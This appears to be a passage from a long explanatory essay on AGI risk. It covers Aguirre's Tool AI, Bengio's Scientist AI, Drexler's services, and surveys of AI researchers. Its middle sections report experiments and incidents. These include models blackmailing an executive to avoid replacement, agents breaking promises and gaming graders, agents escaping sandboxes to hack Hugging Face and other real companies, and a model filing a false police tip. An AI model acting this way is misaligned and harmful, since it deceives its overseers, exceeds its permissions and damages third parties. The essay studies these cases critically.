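General AI might also suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a worldwide moratorium, lasting until 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. As Klotz (2026) recounts in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Metzinger fears a "second explosion of negative phenomenology", or unpleasant experience. The first came when animals evolved the ability to suffer. A company can copy software as often as it likes, so one AI that suffered could soon become millions.

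However, consciousness and general intelligence may not go together. A mouse probably feels pain without having general intelligence, and a generally intelligent machine might feel nothing. The moratorium might therefore allow general AI, or forbid some far simpler systems. Researchers also have no agreed test for consciousness, so the moratorium would stop much of AI research or almost none, depending on how broadly regulators read "risks creating". Metzinger's defenders can answer that the lack of a test is the reason to wait, since nobody could tell whether the harm had begun.

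Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in 2010 that people should not make machines to which they would owe anything, because caring for such machines would divert resources from people and could dehumanise them. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza think instead that the makers of such a machine would have duties like those of a parent. This suggests setting conditions on making such machines rather than banning them, since most people don't think it wrong to have a child who will sometimes suffer. But the makers of the first conscious machine would lack the long experience from which parents know that children can live good lives.

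Klotz questioned in August 2026 whether general intelligence is worth copying at all. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Body size, diet and habitat influenced which species survived the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs, but palaeontologists don't list intelligence among the factors that helped. One study found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. Humans also seem to be the only species that has invented ways to wipe itself out, and Klotz expects even a well-aligned general AI to inherit this tendency.

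The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets a whole group of species, horseshoe crabs, against a single one, *Homo sapiens*. Klotz acknowledges that 300,000 years is too short a record to judge by, that survivors are a biased sample, and that only an intelligent species could deflect an asteroid. The argument weakens the assumption that more intelligence is always better for survival, but it provides little basis for predicting what a particular machine would do.

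### Keeping three properties apart

Aguirre reads the letters in AGI as autonomy (acting independently), generality (coping with many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well), and thinks the danger comes from combining all three at a high level. His alternative is "Tool AI", which covers everything short of that full combination. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, is extremely capable but does nothing else. Systems that combine two of the properties, such as a highly capable general adviser that never acts by itself, are more useful and need more care. He compares Tool AI to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but has no plans of its own, and the full combination to a pet tiger.

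To enforce the distinction, he would make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties, and exempt those that are demonstrably weak, narrow or passive. He would also cap computing power, for example at 10²⁷ operations to train a model and 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. Only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could build the checks into the hardware.

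The caps are the easiest part to verify but the least closely connected to the danger. A count of operations does not show whether a system is autonomous, and better algorithms can get more from the same number of operations. Aguirre expects that the caps will need to come down as algorithms improve. He treats them as a backstop that gives people more time, and leaves open building AGI later if people can prove they control it and decide together that they want it.

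### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said in Transformer in October 2026 that he had long played down its dangers. He wants to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the data. The other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories. Suppose one theory of a disease has a 70% probability of being right and predicts a 90% chance that a patient will recover, while a rival theory has a 30% probability and predicts a 20% chance. The system should answer 69% (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20), whereas a system that used only the most probable theory would answer 90%.

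Bengio and his colleagues proposed using their alternative to help human scientists, check the actions of other AI systems, and study how to build superintelligence more safely. Bengio therefore objects to the usual way of building very capable AI, not to the capability itself.

In his view, today's models can acquire unwanted goals because they learn to imitate people, who want things, and because developers then reward them for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to remove both sources.

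The proposal addresses imitation by changing the training data. If a website says that a herb cures migraine, the system is told that the website made this claim on a certain date, which is true whether or not the herb works. Only measurements, proofs and the results of running programs count directly as facts. The system then has to explain why the claim was made, which may be because the herb works or because the website sells it. To do this well, it must estimate whether the herb works, and a user can ask for that estimate rather than for text like what people write about herbs. Similarly, the system treats a sentence in which somebody begs not to die as evidence about the writer rather than as text to imitate.

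The second change concerns rewards. Suppose developers reward a system whenever its forecast of a bank failure comes true. The system could learn that confidently predicting a failure makes customers withdraw their money, which brings the bank down. Bengio and colleagues rule out this kind of training by scoring the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, never on what happens after it answers. They call this "consequence invariance". The system can still predict what its answers would cause, but training gives it no reason to prefer one result to another.

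A separate program releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the risk is 0.1% with no answer and 1% with the answer, the odds rise about tenfold. If the answer would raise the risk only to 0.2%, the odds roughly double. With the limit set at a threefold rise, the program would withhold the first answer and release the second.

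This check works only if the predictor is honest about harm, so Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce one that lies. They prove that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up at any given level of accuracy, before training favours some predictors over others, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require many false assurances that fit together, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern.

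The inequality is simple, and nearly all the difficulty lies in C. People who fear hidden goals suspect that a system might develop them because they improve its predictions, in which case training would favour dangerous predictors without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a system would have to reveal its scheming in its explanations or else make coordinated errors that lower its score. They admit that it could hold beliefs it can't put into words, so the reply is incomplete. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments that could test those assumptions.

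Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, as Booth (2025) reported in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, and in September 2026 Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, initially as a guard on other companies' models, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable article from November 2026. The whole design depends on relabelling the training text, but the July paper lists what the relabelling must achieve without giving a finished algorithm.

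Even a perfect Scientist AI would not resolve Nielsen's worry, because the safety case does not cover deliberate misuse. Accurate information about biology is useful to poisoners as well as doctors. The release check could block a poisoner's questions, but only while the system's operators kept it switched on.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that general abilities don't require a single general agent. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services that each do a limited job and then stop. In drug research, one service might search the literature, a second propose molecules and a third predict which are toxic, with chemists choosing what to make. Other services would design new services. Together they could eventually do any task, including AI research, though none of them would have a long-term goal of its own.

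Aguirre recommends the same structure because people could inspect what passes between the parts, and no part would come close to being AGI. He concedes it might take more engineering than training one enormous network, but hopes that limits on computing power would make it the practical choice.

A collection of harmless parts can still behave like an agent. A large company may dominate a market even if none of its clerks is trying to. Having people make decisions between one service and the next also takes time. If the chemists approve 98 of every 100 molecules that the software suggests, their employer will be tempted to skip the approval, and a competitor may already have done so.

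### What narrow systems can deliver

The best evidence for the tool-builders is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Biologists had worked on this problem for fifty years before AlphaFold largely solved it for single proteins. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold can't hold a conversation or make a plan. Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power behind GPT-4, so none of the caps he proposes would have restricted it.

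AlphaFold had unusual advantages, however. Biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of well over 100,000 proteins, which gave DeepMind plenty of examples, and anyone could score a prediction by comparing it with the measured shape. Many important problems have neither plentiful examples nor an easy way to score answers. Aguirre himself points to self-driving cars, which need a wide knowledge of the world to cope with a mattress on the motorway, even though driving looks like a narrow task.

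Mathematics allows a fairly direct comparison between specialized and general systems. In 2024, two DeepMind systems built for mathematics, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, a version of Gemini, the company's general model, reached gold. The research results of 2026 also came from general models. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents worked over 88 hours to produce OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In December, DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital reports that a team of agents running on Gemini 4 found the proof with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

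These results are strong evidence against the claim that narrow tools can do everything. The agents had to decide which approaches to try and when to abandon them, which takes both generality and considerable autonomy. But they didn't need much power over the world. A computer can check a finished proof line by line, so mathematicians don't have to trust the agent that wrote it, and an agent doing mathematics doesn't need a bank account or an internet connection. Developers could perhaps get this kind of benefit from capable general agents while strictly limiting what the agents can access. They would have to enforce those limits, because frontier models have already escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, as Be Giant mentions.

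Medicine is harder to confine in this way, because researchers have to test drugs on patients and no program can prove beforehand that a drug will work. Aguirre relies instead on human researchers. He argues that the world already has millions of talented ones and that better tools would make them much more productive. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without larger successors. Aguirre accepts that cures would arrive later without AGI and calls this "a real cost".

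### Turning a tool into an agent

The most practical objection to all these proposals is that a good enough tool is almost an agent already. For example, someone could write a short program that asks a question-answering system which action is most likely to increase a company's profits, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. The combined system pursues profit for as long as it runs, even though the question-answering system has no goals. Better answers make the agent more capable, and adding the loop takes very little work compared with training the model.

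Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that people can't easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly, or that avoid questions about what to do. Both limits would make the tool less useful, so its owners would have a reason to remove them. Nielsen expects owners to try, because personal assistants, trading systems and military robots all work better with more freedom to act, and the market doesn't reward safety to the same extent.

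Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor inside an agent. An agent built around an honest predictor might still be safer than today's agents, because its goal would be written in a program that people can read and the predictor could veto harmful steps. But the goal could be bad, and an agent that takes thousands of steps could do harm that isn't apparent from any single step. The proof in the July paper does not cover the safety of such agents. LawZero says its current research is aimed at building them.

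## What experiments and real incidents show

Current models already misbehave in ways that bear on the arguments for caution, although nobody can test a general AI until one exists. Since 2025, researchers have trained models on narrow kinds of bad behaviour, placed them in staged conflicts of interest, and changed which behaviour they expect to be rewarded. In 2026, models also did things on other people's computers that nobody had asked for.

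### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions selected to bring out the effect, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, and some recommended that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

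*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model trained this way can still refuse direct requests for harm while becoming more misaligned in open-ended conversation. The effect differs from a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse.

Companies could cause the effect by accident, without choosing to train a model on sabotage, because they train on far more text than anyone can read. Later experiments produced it with bad medical advice and risky financial tips, which could slip in unnoticed. Those experiments used the newer model families Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and all three were susceptible. In some models, up to half the answers were misaligned, according to the version of Betley's study that *Nature* published in 2026.

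Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect also varied considerably between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could partly predict where the effect would appear. This suggests that the training draws on something the model had already learned, as one would expect from Marks and colleagues' account of the Assistant character.

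### Models in a conflict of interest

Anthropic's "Agentic Misalignment" study of June 2025 tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the assistant reads that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. The researchers ran this scenario 100 times per model. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of the five models in the main comparison, at 79%.

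In a more extreme version, the executive's life was in danger and the assistant could cancel the emergency alert. Most of the models would let him die if he both threatened to replace them and opposed their assigned goal. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived". According to The Decoder, the models mostly behaved safely without a threat or a conflicting goal, and instructions against harmful behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it.

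The researchers had arranged the emails so that blackmail was the obvious way out, and a model might have treated the scenario as a story. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence that the model was not simply playing along with a fiction, although its written reasoning may not have matched what drove its behaviour.

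The Jerusalem Post reports that later Claude models, starting with Haiku 4.5, don't blackmail anyone in this test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence for the theory that an agent protects itself because survival helps with its task, since the model may have been copying how AI behaves in fiction.

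Anthropic still treats the wider problem as open, and its 2026 follow-up describes agents that altered records, hid a change to some code or acted to protect another model. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported another test, which involved a fictional plan to release a model that seemed to have failed a safety check. Claude kept raising the alarm after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it to stop. Many people would approve of that, but the model was also overruling the person in charge. The Bureau points out that such scenarios are deliberately constructed, which raises questions about the companies' incentives and how much the results can prove.

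### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (usually an automated program) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model seeking high scores behaves exactly like one trying to do what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

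Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted the task finished at any cost. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The percentages below show how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs each.

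| Version of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Switching the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late version. The late version had been breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. The results showed that it would keep its word if it expected the grader to reward that, whatever its developers wanted.

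A second test, which tempted the models to falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. In 14 coding tests, the team also used harmless questions of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented European law. The result changed little when the documents set users against leaders, so later versions were not simply more responsive to documents of any kind. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, supplied two other models that it had trained to cheat on coding tests. After this training, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

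All the o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, so they don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The tasks were mostly short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Such changes would affect the absolute rates more than the comparison between early and late versions, because both were trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether later versions had just learned the documents better, and concluded that this could not explain the trend.

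### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must find a flaw in practice software and use it to retrieve a secret answer. The company had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but many got online and began to cooperate. While searching for answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

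OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for its messaging system. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. In updates to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents also took over part of its own research network and used four accounts on four other services.

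OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered the public models or datasets it hosts, according to Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face's staff stopped the intrusion themselves and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own models. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July didn't know the extent of this activity.

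The agents appear to have been trying mainly to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet those made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves during the incident. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they went on attacking Hugging Face for days because they had inferred from public descriptions of the test that the grader would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's grader made no such check, and the extra effort did not raise their scores. Højmark and colleagues measured the same behaviour in staged tests, though in this incident the agents were also wrong about what the grader checked.

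Some agents noted that what they were doing was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to take part, and one agent objected to another's proposal to email a dataset's owner. OpenAI traces some of the behaviour to training. Complex cheating had become more common during a run that contributed to the research model, and the training had reinforced it.

OpenAI withdrew the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It also began to reward models for recognising when a task is impossible and stopping safely. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Amodei later used it to argue for pacing.

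A sceptic can point out that OpenAI had told these models to hack and had removed the safeguards. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* treats the episode as a reminder of old security lessons, in which only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new. That is reasonable advice for network defenders, but the autonomy matters most to people who worry about control, because the agents chose a target that no human had given them.

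### Anthropic's incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own hacking tests, and in September it added a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the tests connected, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In its September assessment, Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real.

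Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet around them was simulated. It later withdrew that judgment. Its researchers edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, then reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

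Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less serious actions. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. The model filled in the police tip form, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The instructions are an example of Hadfield-Menell's incomplete contract, because they left out a rule against inventing evidence in a murder case, which most human employees would not need.

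The website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later and called the delay "unacceptable". In other cases, Claude submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so, ran commands on outside servers, or reached data meant for paying users. Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning the model works around an obstacle instead of giving up, and rates the real-world impact as minimal. It notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and began changing its training. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026).

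Haiku 4.5 was also the first model to get a perfect score on the blackmail test, but its good behaviour there did not predict what it would do with a police form.

### Staged temptations and real accidents

An experimenter can run the same scenario hundreds of times and change one detail, which is how Højmark's team could attribute a change in honesty to a belief about the grader. But the experimenter also chooses the temptation. A 96% rate of blackmail in one set of fictional emails can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone, since few assistants will ever face a threat of replacement and a compromising secret at the same time.

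Nobody designed the real incidents to produce a striking result, and they harmed real organisations. But there are few of them, and the public usually depends on the company responsible to find and describe them fairly. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four hacking incidents. A second search covered 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Even a search that large doesn't give a failure rate, because in most of the transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to do anything similar.

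A company may want to play down its mistakes, or may benefit from a reputation for building formidable machines. Outside organisations provide some checks. Hugging Face reported its break-in before OpenAI did, METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* and its September assessment, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own tests of Mythos 5.

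Experiments and real incidents are most useful together. Anthropic built a simulation of the Hugging Face attack in which an agent could not complete its task honestly. None of Anthropic's released models attacked in any version of the simulation. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flawed grading attacked in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's explanation that cheating in training contributed to the real attack, though the uncertainty range for the 38% figure is about 26% to 52%. A model in any simulation of this kind is correct if it writes that nothing around it is real, so its behaviour may not carry over to real systems.

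### Do more capable models behave better?

AI companies respond to worries about such incidents by pointing out that more capable models usually follow people's intentions better. These models are more likely to understand the purpose of a badly worded request, and the companies have also improved their training. In coding tests that began partway through a risky session, Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of an Anthropic report.

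Anthropic's simulations of its own hacking incidents had more mixed results. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organisation's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, but the older, less capable Opus 4.6 did so in 21%, and Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate at 12%. The trend was much clearer on a separate test of whether models would try to leave the environment set up for them. Opus 4.6 tried in 56% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Capability and good behaviour have often improved together, but Mythos 5 is a clear exception, and Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this.

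The counterargument is that rarer failures can still do more damage in total. Suppose a coding assistant makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and each mistake costs $500 to repair. The average cost is 50 cents a task. If its successor makes a serious mistake in only one task out of 10,000, but works on live servers where each mistake costs $20,000, the average rises to $2. People tend to give a more capable model more freedom and check its work less, which makes each failure more damaging. In 2026 a small model's false tip ended up in a spam folder, while OpenAI's far more capable research model got into dozens of servers belonging to another company.

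The companies' reply could still be right, because reliability could improve faster than the damage grows, and may already be doing so for ordinary tasks. But averages don't capture the case that worries cautious researchers most, a single failure that nobody can repair.

### Which parts of the theory the findings support

The evidence most strongly supports the claim that developers find it hard to give a machine the objective they intend. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, but its agents pursued a passing grade. In Betley's experiment, a flaw in one narrow skill spread to subjects that the training never mentioned, although most answers remained normal. This weakens the reassuring idea that a failed attempt at a helpful assistant will still resemble one in most respects.

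The incidents also show that moral understanding does not dependably make a machine safe, though it had some effect. Several OpenAI agents wrote that the attack was wrong or outside their task, then continued, one of them after getting a go-ahead from another agent that had no authority to give one. Other agents reached the same judgment and withdrew.

Evidence is weaker for the idea that agents pursue instrumental goals, such as resources and survival, whatever their task. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This fits the theory well, but the agents had a hacking task, and hackers routinely collect credentials. The same behavior during an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday, would be stronger evidence. The blackmail experiment did involve self-preservation, but imitation of stories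 about evil AI is a serious alternative explanation.

The incidents also don't clearly show models with lasting aims of their own. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases. OpenAI's agents are a more complicated case because some of them adopted goals from one another. According to Gridinsoft, Reuters reported that one OpenAI agent had allegedly left notes for later versions about escaping the company's restrictions, but Reuters could not connect the notes to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

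Neither the experiments nor the incidents tested the last steps of the argument. People noticed the Hugging Face attack late, but they stopped it. No model in these studies was far more intelligent than the people supervising it, and none was improving its own successors without them. A realistic test of whether people could stop such a machine would risk losing control of it.

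## What surveys of researchers show

There is no safe way to test whether artificial general intelligence can be controlled, so people must rely partly on the judgment of those who know the technology best. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed people who had published at five leading conferences or in a leading journal for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London wrote to people with papers in an online archive for *What are AI researchers worried about?* AAAI polled its community for its 2025 report. Field (2025) emailed a smaller group, mostly conference authors, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI.

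| Survey | Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Field | by early 2025 | 111 | about 10% |
| AAAI | by March 2025 | 475 | not given |

All these answers were given before the spring of 2025, although the final versions of two of the papers appeared later. Low response rates are normal in large surveys of scientists, but the London figure includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The team analysed answers from a smaller group of 4,260 people, or 4.3% of the 99,516 it had invited.

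### Risk and benefit before AGI

In AAAI's survey, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, while the other 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, and 82% thought privately developed AGI should be under public control, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

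These answers are compatible. If the same people answered every question, at least 47% both preferred to aim for a balance of risk and benefit and opposed a halt (77 + 70 − 100), and at least 29% gave all three majority answers. Wanting research to have a different aim is a much milder position than wanting it to stop. The proposed halt would also have lasted until researchers could fully control AGI, which might never happen. Someone could oppose that halt and still want slower work or stricter conditions before each new step. Others may have doubted only that a halt would work. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that the majority either did not support a halt or thought it unenforceable.

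Public control addresses a separate worry about who would own AGI. A respondent might agree with Aguirre that even obedient AGI would give its owners too much power, and still want the research to continue. Someone who hopes that nobody builds AGI could also prefer public control if a company builds it anyway.

AAAI described the answers as showing a "cautious yet forward-moving approach", in a passage that Gizmodo quotes. This is fair, but the 77% who favored an acceptable balance of risk and benefit are weaker evidence of reluctance than they first appear, because few people would vote against such a balance and many who are building AGI believe it will have one. The clearest measure of strong reluctance is support for a halt, which was at most 30%.

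The number of people these percentages represent is also uncertain, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55% answered on reasoning and 31% on robots and other embodied AI. Most of the percentages AAAI gives for ethics and safety, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, which suggests that only about a third of the 475 respondents answered those questions. The group that answered on AGI may have been just as small, and especially interested in the subject.

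### A forecast that events overtook

AAAI also found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. That finding predates the results of 2026, when general models solved the Navier–Stokes problem and could finish some programming tasks that take a person a working week.

The mood was quite different in early 2025, when Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* quoted Stuart Russell as saying that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive". The article also cited the fact that GPT-5 had not been released as a sign of trouble. Of the AAAI respondents who answered on reasoning, 62% thought that symbolic techniques, which work by explicit rules, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasoned like a person.

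The 76% may have been partly right, because "current approaches" is vague. Besides making models larger, companies trained them to reason at length, which Live Science had described as an exciting path forward. Researchers still disagree about whether the result is AGI. The respondents' doubts about current approaches may help explain the vote against a halt. A researcher who thought the companies' approaches were unlikely to produce AGI had less reason to want them stopped, and might answer differently in late 2026.

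### Optimists who allow for extinction

Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 38% gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes (the example in the question was human extinction). The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5%.

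A researcher can expect more good than harm and still see a risk of an extremely bad outcome. Suppose a researcher gives a 25% chance to extremely good outcomes, 35% to good, 20% to neutral, 10% to bad and 10% to extremely bad. This researcher thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a bad one, but also sees a one-in-ten chance of something like extinction. Among those who expected more good than harm, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes.

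Each respondent also received one of three more direct questions about extinction, and the share of worried answers depended on the wording.

| What the question asked about | Respondents | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 38% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
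| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 51% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 41% |

More respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction from an inability to control AI than to extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, and a gap of four points between groups of this size could be due to chance. Naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. Either way, the difference between 38% and 51% is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is.

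Despite these worries, most respondents did not favor slowing down. Grace and colleagues asked what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally, so that no project would fall behind a rival by slowing down. Even so, only 35% chose slower progress, including 5% who chose much slower, while 27% chose the current speed and 39% chose faster progress.

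In the London survey, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI "as quickly as possible" and 29% were in favour, according to Tech Brew (2025). These researchers seem more cautious than Grace's respondents, but "as quickly as possible" is an extreme, and only 16% of Grace's respondents chose "much faster". The "current speed" in her survey was also that of 2023, and someone who was content with it might find the pace of late 2026 alarming.

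Support for safety research was much broader. About 70% of respondents thought society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016. Grace and colleagues also presented Russell's version of the King Midas problem, in which a highly capable machine carries out a request literally and so defeats its purpose. Of the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents generally did not think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

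Respondents were also ambivalent about runaway improvement. The median answer gave even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, but the median chance that AI would become vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 10%. Of eleven traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043, the median respondent thought only one, taking actions to gain power, was less likely than not. Many researchers evidently accept parts of the theoretical case for danger without finding its conclusion urgent or even probable.

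### What worries researchers most

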